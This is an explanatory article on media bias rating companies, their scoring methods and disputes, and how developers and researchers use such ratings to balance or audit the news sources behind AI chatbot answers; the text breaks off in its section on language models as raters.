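# Media bias ratings as a basis for political even-handedness in AI

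## Media bias ratings and how AI systems use them

A media bias rating is a published judgement of where a news outlet sits on a left-right political scale, a position called the outlet's lean. Three American companies, AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check, publish widely used ratings, mainly for people who want to know the politics of what they read. Now that chatbots look up web pages to answer questions about the news, developers and researchers also use the ratings to pick a politically mixed set of sources for an AI system, or to check which way the sources behind its answers lean. They usually aim for some form of even-handedness, which here means treating opposing political views with the same depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

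AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check all rate The New York Times left of center, but their scores do not convert into one another because each company built its own scale. Only AllSides rates the paper's reporting and opinion separately. Its *Media Bias Chart* (2019), which the company still updates, puts the news pages in Lean Left and the opinion pages in Left. AllSides' *What does a “Lean Left” media bias rating mean?* explains that its five categories are bands on a meter from −6 to +6, with Lean Left covering −2.99 to −1.00 and Center covering −0.99 to +0.99. Ad Fontes Media's *The New York Times Bias and Reliability* gives the paper as a whole a score of −7.82, on a scale from −42 on the left to +42 on the right. Media Bias/Fact Check rates it Left-Center, with a score of −4.1.

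Most of the evidence on these ratings comes from the United States, and so does the scale. AllSides lists food stamps, Medicare and help with student loans among the things that a Lean Left outlet may favour. It rates foreign outlets on the same scale, with Le Monde as Left and BBC News as Center. Lai, Zou and colleagues point out in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) that "Center" marks a position relative to other outlets and does not mean that the reporting is neutral.

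Reliability ratings, unlike bias ratings, judge an outlet's accuracy and editorial standards, whatever its politics. Ad Fontes Media publishes both kinds, and gives the Times 40.85 for reliability on a scale from 0 to 64, where scores above 36 are generally good. To score an article's bias, the company's analysts look at its language, its political position and how it compares with other coverage of the same topic. For reliability, they look at its truthfulness, manner of expression, headline and graphics. NewsGuard, another American company, rates sites only for reliability, scoring them out of 100 against nine journalistic criteria that NewsGuard (2026) calls apolitical. People who write about the field sometimes confuse the two kinds of rating. For example, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025), a survey of these companies, lists NewsGuard among the firms that rate outlets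 on bias.

### From the outlet to the answer

A language model that answers only from its training can't cover the latest news or cite a source page. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of the method, describes three parts. A query encoder turns the user's question into a form suited to searching. A retriever uses that query to fetch a ranked list of documents from a collection, which may be a private archive or the open web. A generator, which is the language model, writes the answer from the question and the documents. A developer who wants political balance can therefore intervene before the generator runs, either by admitting only certain outlets to the collection or by reserving places on the ranked list for each side.

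Several steps separate an outlet's rating from an AI system's answer. An outlet publishes articles, and a rating company assigns the outlet a lean. A developer uses the rating to choose sources, perhaps giving left, centre and right a set share each, a practice called source balancing. When a user asks a question, the retriever fetches individual articles from those sources. The model writes an answer from them, keeping some facts and dropping others. A user, an auditor or the developer then judges whether the answer is even-handed. The rating describes the outlet, but the user typically sees only the answer, not the competing accounts that went into it.

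### Four uses of a rating

The most ambitious use of bias ratings is to choose the sources for an AI system's answers. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could answer political claims with credible news reports. To select sources, they looked up outlets' political lean and factual record on the AllSides and Ad Fontes charts and cross-checked the results with Ground News, a news aggregator. The ten outlets they chose were the Washington Examiner, the New York Post and Fox News on the right; AP News, The Economist and the BBC in the centre; and The New York Times, CNN, the Washington Post and MSNBC on the left.

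The cross-check was weaker than it looks. Ground News takes its bias ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check, according to CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025), so it could give the researchers at most one new source of ratings.

The team gave three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) twelve statements about American politics, eight of them false, and ran each statement 160 times. The model first had to prove or disprove the statement by citing headlines from the ten outlets, then turn the result into a persuasive text. The prompt listed the outlets, but the system retrieved no articles, so the models had to work from memory. When the team looked up the headlines through a news search service, 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations resembled nothing the service returned, as did 1,795 of Claude's 1,805 and 322 of Gemini's 344. The search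 may have missed a few real articles, but at these rates the models had made up most of the headlines.

The models' texts also did not preserve the list's balance. ChatGPT and Claude named the Washington Post, the Times and CNN far more often than the three right-leaning outlets, and 99.4% of Gemini's final texts named none of the ten. These are small models from 2024, and a system with web search doesn't have to invent headlines, but it can still use the outlets on a balanced list unevenly.

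Ratings can also be shown directly to readers as labels. In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) extended its browser add-on so that its scores appear beside each source that ChatGPT or Google's Gemini cites. In the company's example, an answer about Ukrainian border crossings cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, and the add-on showed the agency's score of 15 out of 100 with a warning to proceed with "maximum caution". Neither chatbot has the labels built in, so only people who pay $4.95 a month see them. The labels show an outlet's reliability but not its political lean, which chatbots seldom mention themselves. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that when NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on election questions in 2026, only one answer in 168 identified a cited site as partisan.

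Ground News labels outlets by political lean. In September 2025, CJR looked at its page on Florida's decision to end vaccine mandates, which showed a coloured bar and a handful of AI-written bullet points. Of the 69 articles behind the story, 55% came from outlets in the centre, 37% from the left and 5% from the right. Only paying subscribers could see the factuality ratings.

A third use is auditing, in which a researcher collects the sources that AI systems cite and looks up the lean of each. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 real conversations with twelve search models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The conversations contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang measured lean with audience scores, which are based on the party affiliation of the people who read or share an outlet, in this case Twitter users whom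 researchers had matched to voter records. The scores run from −1 for outlets that mostly Democrats share to +1 for outlets that mostly Republicans share, and Yang counted outlets between −0.33 and +0.33 as centrist. The scores covered 98.6% of the news citations. Because Yang rated the outlets' quality separately, from another dataset, the paper could report both that the citations leaned left and that low-quality sources were rare. An audit doesn't change the system, but its result depends on the scores and on where the auditor sets the cutoffs.

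The last use of ratings, and the least visible to the public, is to label training and test data. Lai and colleagues built a test of 1,907 questions, each with one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, labelled according to AllSides' rating of the outlet. They also adapted AllSides' list of bias types to judge whether individual facts were slanted, so the test relies on one company's view of bias in two ways. In the example they print, the left-leaning article is from NBC News, the right-leaning one is from Fox News, and the centre text is by Henry A. Brechter, AllSides' editor in chief.

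*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested nine language models on 12,000 articles from an older corpus of some 35,000 with AllSides labels. The models sorted the articles into left, centre and right, and the study compared the results with the labels. This method can make a mistake in the label look like a mistake by the model. Ratings are also used to train models. Ad Fontes Media started with 70,000 items that its human analysts had rated and built AI models that score new articles every day.

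### Who balances sources by rating

Outside research, few systems seem to balance sources strictly by giving each side a set share. AllSides comes close on its own site by offering articles from the left, centre and right on each topic, but human staff write its summaries. The search tool Freespoke returns results already sorted by political lean. Ground News makes heavy use of AI, which writes about 30,000 summaries a day from more than 40,000 outlets. On the Florida story, though, it showed the shortage of right-leaning coverage without correcting it.

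NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that NewsGuard launched in June 2026, selects its sources by ratings of reliability, not political bias. It draws on about 12,000 publishers that score at least 60 and excludes any run by "hostile foreign adversaries". Such a filter can still shift the political mix of sources. Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker.’*, a critical article in a conservative outlet, cites a study in which right-leaning sources averaged 26.4 on NewsGuard's scale and left-leaning sources 60.6. These averages do not show how many outlets on each side score at least 60, or whether the gap comes from the outlets' standards or the raters' judgement, a question on which NewsGuard's critics and defenders would disagree. Either way, a developer who screens for reliability and then wants equal shares of left and right may find fewer outlets to choose from on one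 side.

None of the leading AI laboratories appears to have said that it balances the sources of its answers by bias rating. The closest is an instruction from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to The Decoder, the July 2025 system prompt for xAI's model Grok 4 included a request for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before the user's question. Fortune (2025) found that Grok's instructions that month also included a line to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The reported wording doesn't mention bias ratings or specify what share of sources each side should get, so the model has to determine whom a source represents.

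Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Washington Free Beacon that no AI company had licensed NewsGuard's ratings of domestic news sites. They had bought only a service that screens out state-run media. This is weak evidence that AI companies don't use bias ratings, because NewsGuard is only one vendor and its ratings measure reliability. Ratings can also be used without a licence. AllSides told CJR that Ground News uses its ratings without formal permission, and an AI laboratory could be doing the same without announcing it. On the public record, though, balancing sources by bias rating is only a research design and a proposal, and the ratings are currently used more in audits and datasets.

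### What would have to be true

Whether the proposal is a good one depends on four conditions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

A media bias rating has to measure political lean. If it also partly measures accuracy or the raters' own politics, equal shares of sources rated left and right are not actually equal. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what its publisher says it measures. Researchers can test it by comparing the ratings of people who work independently and by checking ratings against evidence the raters did not use.

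The rating also has to be accurate for the article that the retriever fetched. AllSides gives the Times two different bias ratings, so a system that applies a single label to every page from nytimes.com will mislabel some of them.

The scale also has to cover what matters politically. Users mostly ask about particular questions, and an outlet's general lean may not predict the stance a document takes on one of them. There may also be more than two or three stances worth hearing. Brechter told CJR that AllSides' current system is "too confined to the left/right binary", and the company is developing an AI tool to set out perhaps as many as ten positions on an issue.

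Balance in the sources also has to carry through to the answers, which may not happen automatically. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested Truth Search, the chatbot that Donald Trump's social network Truth Social runs on Perplexity's search engine. The chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its answers to two political quizzes came out left of centre. Quizzes are a crude measure, though, and many of the cited articles had little to do with the question, so the model may well have answered without using them.

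## How rating companies score an outlet

AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check publish panel ratings, in which people read some of an outlet's content and score it. Whether the scores measure political lean depends on who those people are, what they read and how the company turns their opinions into one number. The three companies differ considerably on all three.

### AllSides: a public survey and a panel

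AllSides wants its ratings to reflect "the average judgment of all Americans". One of its two main methods is a blind survey, in which members of the public read an outlet's headlines and articles with the branding removed and rate them on an 11-point scale. Respondents also state their own politics, from Left to Right. AllSides averages the answers within each political group and then across the groups, so that one side can't dominate the result by volunteering in greater numbers. It recruits respondents largely through its own newsletter, website and social media, according to Poynter (2021), a journalism institute that reviewed the bias charts. The averaging corrects for respondents' politics, but not for other differences between people who volunteer to rate the news and the general public.

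The other main method is the editorial review. Six to nine reviewers, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, look at an outlet's homepage, photos and articles going back as far as six months. Each reviewer first forms a private opinion. The panel then discusses what it saw, and each member gives a score from −6 to +6. AllSides averages the scores within each of the three camps, then averages the three results, though the panel can substitute another number if everyone present agrees. AllSides doesn't use a scoring rubric because it thinks fixed weights mislead. If a neutral photo scores 0 for bias and a wildly slanted headline scores 8, a formula gives a moderate 4, even though most readers would mainly notice the headline. That is a fair point, but without a rubric, outsiders have no rule for reproducing a score.

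In a newer, more structured version of the review, six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles, drawn at random from an outlet's homepage over several days. The articles count for more than the headlines. AllSides (2026) reports that the first outlet reviewed this way was The Bulwark, which moved from Lean Right to Left with a score of −3.57. All three articles AllSides gives as examples criticise Donald Trump or his policies, so the score may partly reflect opposition to one president.

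AllSides combines blind surveys with panel reviews. In December 2024, for example, 761 people rated five outlets in a blind survey, and AllSides then compared the results with its panels' reviews.

| Outlet | Blind survey | Panel review | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | −2.03, Lean Left | −2.67, Lean Left | −3.10, Left (unchanged) |
| Breitbart | +6.49, Right | none reported | Right (unchanged) |
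| Washington Post | −1.01, Lean Left | −1.63, Lean Left | −1.63, Lean Left |
| WIRED | −0.31, Center | Left, in two reviews | −4.07, Left |
| Washington Times | +0.04, Center | +2.57, Lean Right | +2.00, Lean Right (unchanged) |

Breitbart's score is above 6 because the survey scale runs to ±9, while AllSides caps the published rating at ±6.

Respondents in every political group placed the Associated Press (AP) in Lean Left and Breitbart in Right. They split over the Washington Post, which people on the left rated Center and people in the centre and on the right rated Lean Left. The Post's overall score of −1.01 only just falls in the Lean Left band, so giving the left-leaning groups slightly more weight would have moved it to Center.

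For three of the five outlets, the final category differs from the one the public chose. AllSides followed its panels on WIRED and the Washington Times. There are reasons to prefer the panel, since the WIRED panel concentrated on the magazine's political coverage and AllSides acknowledges that its surveys show people only a small sample without pictures. But a rating nearly four points away from the survey result is hard to describe as the average judgement of Americans.

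The AP scored −3.72 in a blind survey in October 2024, −2.67 from a panel in November and −2.03 in a survey in December. Under AllSides' rules, all three results were recent enough to count in full, and their plain average is −2.81, which is Lean Left. AllSides nevertheless kept its existing Left rating, as its rules allow, and planned another review. The two surveys were only two months apart but differed by 1.69 points, and the whole Lean Left band is about two points wide.

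Some outlets get only an independent review, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis. One reviewer examines the content and reaches a general conclusion, usually to provide a first rating. AllSides publishes its confidence in each rating as low or initial, medium, or high, depending on how many methods it has applied and whether they agree. Confidence can also be high when an outlet declares its politics. AllSides rated Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, through an independent review alone, but has high confidence in the rating because the group openly says it is progressive.

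AllSides gives a full review or survey its full weight for seven months, then reduces that to 55% at 15 months and 10% at 24 months. Readers can vote on whether they agree with a rating, but the votes can only prompt a new review. AllSides now lists more than 3,700 sources and shows when it last updated each rating.

### Ad Fontes Media: three analysts per article

Ad Fontes calculates an outlet's score from the scores of individual articles. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff of 40 analysts, whom the company classes as left, centre or right based on how they describe themselves, a questionnaire on 23 topics such as gun rights and taxation, and their colleagues' opinions. An earlier version, *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper* (Otero, 2021), is more explicit about the cut-offs. Analysts answered on 18 issues, each scored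 from −2 to +2. A total more than 10 points from zero made someone left or right, and one less than 4 points from zero made them a centrist. The company decided the cases in between individually.

One analyst from each camp joins a video call. Each reads the article and independently scores its bias and reliability, then a facilitator shows everyone the scores. If all three are within eight points of one another on both scales, their average becomes the article's score. Otherwise, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, the article goes to a second panel. Eight points is a generous allowance near the middle of the scale. Bias scores of −8, −4 and 0 would pass without discussion, though −8 counts as a leftward skew and 0 is the exact middle.

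Ad Fontes gives its analysts a reference point that AllSides' reviewers lack, because it defines its bias categories by the policy positions of current American elected officials. The median leaders of each party mark the line between "Strong" and "Hyper-Partisan", and the most extreme relevant officials mark where "Most Extreme" begins. This makes the scale less arbitrary, but it also means that an outlet's score can change because a party moved. Since March 2025, Ad Fontes has rated foreign outlets that cover their own country's affairs against that country's politics, which AllSides doesn't do. The seven categories of 2021, each 12 points wide, fit the 84-point scale exactly, but the 2026 paper describes nine categories of the same width, which would need 108 points.

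Ad Fontes needs at least 15 articles, collected over several weeks, to rate a website. Staff choose prominent articles, such as those placed high on the page or under a large headline, and include opinion pieces. The outlet's score is a weighted average in which articles count for more the further their bias score is from the middle or the further their reliability score falls below 24. The exact formula is secret. As a hypothetical example, suppose nine articles score 0 for bias and one scores −30. The plain average is −3, which is inside Ad Fontes' middle band of −6 to +6. If the extreme article counts three times, the average becomes −7.5 and the outlet is rated as leaning left.

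Otero and colleagues defend the weighting for reliability by arguing that even a small share of false or misleading content is unacceptable, and that a plain average would score outlets that publish it too highly. The weighting for bias pulls an outlet's score towards that of its opinion content, which they say is largely why The New York Times is rated as skewing left and The Wall Street Journal as skewing right. This may suit a reader choosing a newspaper, but it suits a retriever less well because the retriever often fetches an ordinary news report.

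Popular outlets get new scores most often. In 2021 the company added about 15 articles a month for each of its top 15 sources, but only about five every six months for sources ranked between 200 and 400. It is now phasing out scores more than five years old.

Since 2023 Ad Fontes Media has also sold scores from an AI model, which now rates about 150,000 articles a day. The model's scores differ from analysts' scores for the same articles by about four points on average. The company considers this quite accurate because the standard deviation between its analysts is about three points. But if the analysts' spread were measured as an average distance, like the model's error, it would be three points or less. An average error also doesn't show whether the model tends to miss in one political direction. At the launch, the company wrote that "AI alone isn't accurate enough" and offered the machine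 scores as a supplement to human ones.

### Media Bias/Fact Check: a weighted formula

Media Bias/Fact Check uses the kind of rubric that AllSides rejects. Its *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, divides an outlet's bias score into four components, each scored from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The outlet's economic position and social values each make up 35% of the total, while balance in straight news reporting and bias in editorials each make up 15%.

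The company's own example is an outlet that scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news reporting and 0 on editorials:

0.35 × (−2.5) + 0.35 × (−7.5) + 0.15 × (−5) + 0.15 × 0 = −4.25

The company rounds along the way and gets −4.26. Either figure falls in the Left-Center band, which runs from −2.0 to −4.9.

70% of the score comes from the political positions an outlet promotes, and only 15% from how fairly it reports the news. An outlet with perfectly balanced news pages and −5 on everything else would score −4.25. A developer who wants balanced reporting would need a different part of the score from one who wants a range of political positions, but the single number doesn't show either part separately.

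Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and often read more. Researchers, contractors and volunteers can contribute evidence, but the primary editor has the final say on every rating. The founder and editor is Dave Van Zandt, who has a communications degree and works in healthcare, according to InfluenceWatch's *Media Bias Fact Check*. Unlike the other two companies, this one does not require its reviewers to be balanced by party. It relies on fixed criteria and one editor to keep its ratings consistent, and does not use AI in scoring.

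The four-part formula applies to outlets that the company has reviewed or re-reviewed since January 2025. Older ratings stand until the company reviews those outlets again, so two outlets on the same list may have scores from different methods.

### What an average of the three hides

Ground News combines all three ratings. It shows readers whether a source is on the left, in the centre or on the right, which simplifies an underlying scale of seven labels from Far Left to Far Right. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Ground News* quotes the aggregator as saying that it bases these labels on the average of the three ratings. Vanessa Otero, the chief executive of Ad Fontes, told CJR that hers is the only one of the three companies Ground News pays. Van Zandt said Media Bias/Fact Check had no agreement with Ground News.

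The New York Times's ratings illustrate how to calculate such an average. The simplest way to make the scales comparable is to divide each score by the highest number on its scale, so that every rating runs from −1 to +1. For AllSides, the table uses the middle of the Lean Left band, about −2.

| Rater | Score | End of scale | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides (news pages) | −2.0 | 6 | −0.33 |
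| Ad Fontes Media | −7.82 | 42 | −0.19 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | −4.1 | 10 | −0.41 |
| Average | | | −0.31 |

If the seven labels divide the new scale evenly, Leans Left covers roughly −0.14 to −0.43, and the Times falls in that range. Ground News may convert the scores in some other way, but the same problems arise with any method.

The average depends on which AllSides rating is used. AllSides places the newspaper's opinion pages in the Left band, which has a midpoint of −4.5, or −0.75 after conversion. Using that rating instead of the news rating moves the average to −0.45 and changes the label to Left. Ad Fontes already includes opinion in its score and gives the strongest pieces extra weight, so averaging its score with the AllSides news rating combines a rating that emphasises opinion with one that leaves it out.

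The companies define the ends of their scales differently. On Media Bias/Fact Check's economic component, −10 means communism. Ad Fontes places the far-left end of its scale beyond the most left-wing elected officials in the United States, and AllSides defines −6 only as farthest left. Dividing each score by its scale's maximum treats these endpoints as equivalent.

An average also hides disagreement between raters. Converted scores of −0.62, −0.31 and 0 average to −0.31, as do three scores of −0.31, but in the first case one rater considers the outlet centrist and another considers it clearly left-wing. This disagreement matters when choosing sources. AllSides rated AP as Left in early 2025, and Ground News grouped it with the left that September, but Proma and colleagues included it among the centre outlets on their list of ten. A system built on that list would take some of its "centre"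 coverage from an agency that others classed as left.

### What "centre" means

None of the three companies uses the middle of its scale simply to mean neutral. AllSides rates an outlet Center if it doesn't predictably tilt either way. The outlet may show little bias, or it may show bias in both directions at different times. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) gives the example of a commentator who supports both gun ownership and universal healthcare, and who can be Center while holding strong views on everything. The rating doesn't measure accuracy, which AllSides declines to judge because doing so would make it a "Ministry of Truth".

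Ad Fontes Media places an outlet in its middle band, "Middle or Balanced Bias", if the outlet reports facts with little slant, argues for centrist positions, mixes left-wing and right-wing content, or has nothing to do with politics. Its article *What Does it Mean if a Source has a 'Middle/Balanced' Bias?* puts the National Enquirer in the middle because the paper's celebrity rumours, which score badly for reliability, aren't political.

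Averaging left-wing and right-wing content has caused more trouble. *A media bias chart update*, a Poynter newsletter item, objected that Ad Fontes had placed Joe Rogan's podcast nearer the centre than The Wall Street Journal. Otero replied that some of Rogan's episodes were strongly right-wing and others strongly left-wing, so they averaged out near zero (Poynter, 2023). Most of the Journal articles showed little bias, but several strongly right-wing ones pulled its score to the right. The arithmetic is correct, but it means that a developer can't tell from a score near zero whether a retriever will find sober reporting from that outlet or an argument from one extreme.

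Media Bias/Fact Check comes close to endorsing outlets in the political centre. It labels outlets that score between −1.9 and +1.9 "Least Biased" and describes them as "the most credible media sources". Its separate credibility rating gives an outlet three points for being Least Biased, two for leaning slightly to either side and one for a full Left or Right rating. Two outlets with equally good factual records can therefore get different credibility scores because of their politics, and filtering by that score before balancing left and right favours the centre.

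### Disputes over the raters' own politics

In September 2023 the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, accused Ad Fontes of rigging its ratings. The Federalist's *Meet Ad Fontes Media, the Left's Latest Tool for Annihilating Conservative Voices* (2023) repeated the accusation and dismissed the idea that the analysts were politically diverse. The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit* reported that Ad Fontes had rated 64% of left-leaning outlets as reliable, compared with 32% of right-leaning ones, and 2.9% of left-leaning outlets as unreliable, compared with 29% of right-leaning ones.

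In Ad Fontes Media's *Left and Right Agree*, Otero replied that the watchdog had ignored the middle band and counted every outlet with a nonzero bias score as left or right. Her own count put most of the reliable outlets in the middle, but 204 left-leaning outlets had reliability scores over 40, compared with only 19 right-leaning ones. Below 24, there were 58 outlets on the left and 211 on the right. She suggested as possible reasons that fewer journalists are conservative and that right-leaning outlets do less reporting on subjects such as science and culture, though she called these "initial musings".

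The numbers can't settle the argument, because biased raters and real differences between outlets would both produce them. They also cover only reliability, so the company could be placing outlets correctly from left to right even if the critics are right about its reliability scores.

The critics also saw conformity in Otero's statement that her analysts agree on a score 99% of the time. She replied that the analysts' scores fall within the eight-point range 99% of the time. That is a weaker claim, and it doesn't measure how often the analysts agree independently, since they may discuss an article and revise their scores.

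Otero confirmed to The Daily Wire that most of the company's advisers and investors are on the left, but said that the analysts, who do the rating, are evenly divided politically. An evenly divided panel limits any one analyst's influence, but it can't correct a fault in the categories, which Otero designed and the company trains everyone to use.

She has also taken complaints from both sides as a sign that the chart works, but a rating can annoy both sides and still be wrong, and the two sides may be objecting to different mistakes. One complaint from the left came from a writer for Wonkette, a left-wing satirical site, who protested in the comments on Poynter's review that Ad Fontes had rated Wonkette as both furthest left and least reliable for making jokes.

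AllSides deals with the problem by having its staff disclose their political leanings. They state them on their profile pages, and did so in their introductions when a reporter from CJR joined a meeting. Co-founder John Gable, who describes himself as on the right, once campaigned for the Republicans Mitch McConnell and George H.W. Bush. Conservative critics have relied on the company's labels. ConWebWatch's *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard* describes how the Media Research Center used AllSides' list to decide which outlets were liberal when it set out to show that NewsGuard favoured them.

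Commercial bias is a harder question for AllSides than partisan bias. It has a commercial interest in some of the organisations it rates, because its clients include AP and Newsweek and it sells bias audits to newsrooms. AP's rating hardly looks like a favour, though, since AllSides kept the agency further left than its own latest survey had placed it.

Critics of Media Bias/Fact Check have mostly attacked its method. The Wikipedia article *Media Bias/Fact Check* quotes a 2018 Poynter Institute review that called the method "in no way scientific". The company has since published its weights and scoring levels, but it also states that no accepted scientific standard for measuring media bias exists and that its ratings are human assessments. Researchers still use the ratings heavily. The company cites a 2026 count of 372 scholarly papers that refer to it, 263 of them on misinformation.

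## Scores computed from audiences, text and language models

Panel ratings take a long time to produce, and anyone who dislikes a result can blame the raters' politics. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate an outlet's lean without a panel. Some look at who shares the outlet's links, some compare its wording with that of politicians, and some now ask a language model. These methods can cover far more outlets than a panel, but each measures something slightly different from lean and has its own sources of error.

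### Audience scores

*DomainDemo* (Yang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides audience scores for more than 129,000 websites, over ten times as many as earlier datasets. Yang's audit of the sources that AI search systems cite uses scores from this dataset.

The team started with about 290 million Twitter accounts that had posted between January 2014 and March 2017. It compared their names and stated locations with a national voter file, and accepted a match only if no one else in the same area had that name in either dataset. This produced a panel of more than 1.5 million registered voters. The team then collected the links these voters posted, retweeted or quoted between May 2011 and April 2022, and kept the sites that at least 50 of them had shared.

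The voter file has no party registration for 20 states, where 42.7% of the panel live, so the main scores use an estimate by the data company TargetSmart of how likely each person is to vote Democratic. People above 65% count as Democrats and people below 35% as Republicans, and the scores exclude everyone in between. Among people registered with one of the two parties, the estimate matches the registration 94% of the time.

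The score for a site is

(R − D) / (R + D)

where R is the share of the panel's Republicans who shared the site at least once, and D is the share of its Democrats who did. A negative score means that Democrats are more likely to share the site.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 Republicans and 3,000 of 150,000 Democrats share a site. R is then 0.01 and D is 0.02, which gives

(0.01 − 0.02) / (0.01 + 0.02) = −0.333

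The raw numbers of people would have given −0.5, because this imaginary panel has more Democrats than Republicans. If only 2,950 Democrats had shared the site, the score would be −0.326. Yang's audit drew the line between left and centre at −0.33, so the site would move from left to centre if 50 people out of 150,000 had not shared it.

The audit's cut-off of −0.33 makes the centre very wide, because Democrats are about twice as likely as Republicans to share a site with that score. CNN's published score is −0.132, so Democrats are about 30% more likely to share it. CNN therefore counts as centrist in the audit, whereas Proma and colleagues put it on the left of their list of ten outlets.

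The cut-off comes from the audit, not the dataset. Yang and colleagues warn that even a score of zero does not necessarily mean a site is politically neutral. They also point out that Democrats in the panel share a wider range of sites, an average of 74.9 each compared with 54.5 for Republicans. A site that made up the same proportion of both parties' sharing would therefore score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or about −0.16. CNN is very slightly to the right of that point. This shows how much a label can depend on where the researcher puts the middle, though it isn't a serious finding about CNN.

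Audience scores are typically wrong when the politics of an outlet's readers differ from the politics of its content. The dataset's examples include news9.com, a local outlet in Oklahoma City that scores +0.297, and wickedlocal.com, a local news site in Massachusetts that scores −0.387. Oklahoma votes heavily Republican and Massachusetts heavily Democratic, so two such sites could cover school closures and roadworks in the same way and still get very different scores. A developer who classed outlets below −0.33 as left and wanted equal shares of left and right would give one of the left's places to the Massachusetts site.

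Sharing is also an imperfect sign of approval, since someone who posts an article to mock it counts the same as someone who recommends it. The panel consists of American voters who used Twitter, and they are younger and more often white than registered voters. A foreign newspaper's score reflects only the Americans who share it.

Audience scores still have an advantage over panel ratings because nobody judges the content, so raters' politics can't affect the result. They also cover thousands of small sites that no panel has read. Audience scores match one another more closely than they match panel ratings, as expected if a site's audience and its content are related but different.

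### Scores from citations, phrases and crowds

Researchers who score an outlet's text avoid the problem of local audiences, but they have to decide which features of the text reveal its politics. For *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo counted how often 20 American outlets cited various think tanks and policy groups in their news coverage, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member already had a score for how liberally he or she voted, so a newspaper that cited the same mix of groups as a moderate Democrat got roughly the same score.

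Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average member of Congress. The exceptions were the Washington Times and Fox News's *Special Report*. The news pages of The Wall Street Journal scored furthest left, which surprised many people.

The method assumes that reporters and politicians cite a group for the same reasons. A senator usually cites a think tank to support an argument, but a reporter may cite it because it has good data or because the story needs an opposing view. If Democrats prefer the groups that employ the most academic researchers, a reporter looking only for expertise will get a liberal score.

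In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured the slant of more than 400 daily newspapers by their wording. They searched the Congressional Record for phrases that one party used much more than the other, such as "death tax" among Republicans and "estate tax" among Democrats, then measured how often each phrase appeared in the newspapers. The politics of a newspaper's readers explained its slant much better than the identity of its owner did.

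A phrase count can't distinguish a newspaper's own words from those of someone it quotes, and a short text may contain none of the phrases. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on transcripts of American television news. The method's scores correlated with those of human coders at only 0.119, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

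Phrase counts work better with more text. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) counted partisan terms from Congress in a million articles from 48 outlets, grouped by outlet and year. Outlets that AllSides rates as right-leaning tended to use the Republicans' terms, and those it rates as left-leaning tended to use the Democrats'. The television segments were only about 800 words long, which probably explains much of the difference in results. A developer could reasonably use phrase counts to help rank outlets, but not to label a single article that a retriever has fetched.

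For *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Ceren Budak, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao used machine learning to pick out the political stories from about 800,000 that 15 American outlets had published over a year. They then recruited 749 people online to judge the topic of about 10,500 of the political stories and whether each was favourable or unfavourable to Democrats and to Republicans. The outlets fell in the expected order from left to right but were much closer together than their reputations suggest. Except on political scandals, most coverage was neutral towards both parties. The outlets showed their lean mainly by criticising one side, and seldom by openly supporting the other.

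The main weakness of this approach is that an article can take a political position without mentioning a party. If an article argues for stricter gun laws but mentions neither party, a reader might judge it neutral towards both. The outlets may therefore be further apart on policy than the study found.

The apparent gap between two outlets can also depend on what a text score counts. Dutta and colleagues found that 61.6% of Fox News segments were negative about Democratic viewpoints and 52.5% of MSNBC segments were negative about Republican ones. The two stations look fairly similar by that measure, but 69.8% of Fox's segments reinforced Republican viewpoints, while only 39.3% of MSNBC's reinforced Democratic ones.

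The choice of evidence can reverse a result. An earlier study that Dutta and colleagues discuss scored cable stations by their guests' campaign donations and found that Fox, CNN and MSNBC all moved right after the 2016 election. Dutta and colleagues scored the programmes' language instead and found that only Fox moved right, while CNN and MSNBC moved sharply left. Both results could be correct if CNN and MSNBC invited more Republicans and argued with them.

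### Language models as raters

A language model can rate an outlet from what it learned about the outlet in training or by reading some of the outlet's content. Most tests have used the first method, which needs only the outlet's name or web address.

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the addresses of 5,877 news sites and asked it to place each on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The model had no internet access. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but it declined to rate about two-thirds of the sites. It was more likely to decline when a site was obscure or when Media Bias/Fact Check considered it centrist. A developer who relied on GPT-4 would therefore have had relatively few centre sources to choose from.

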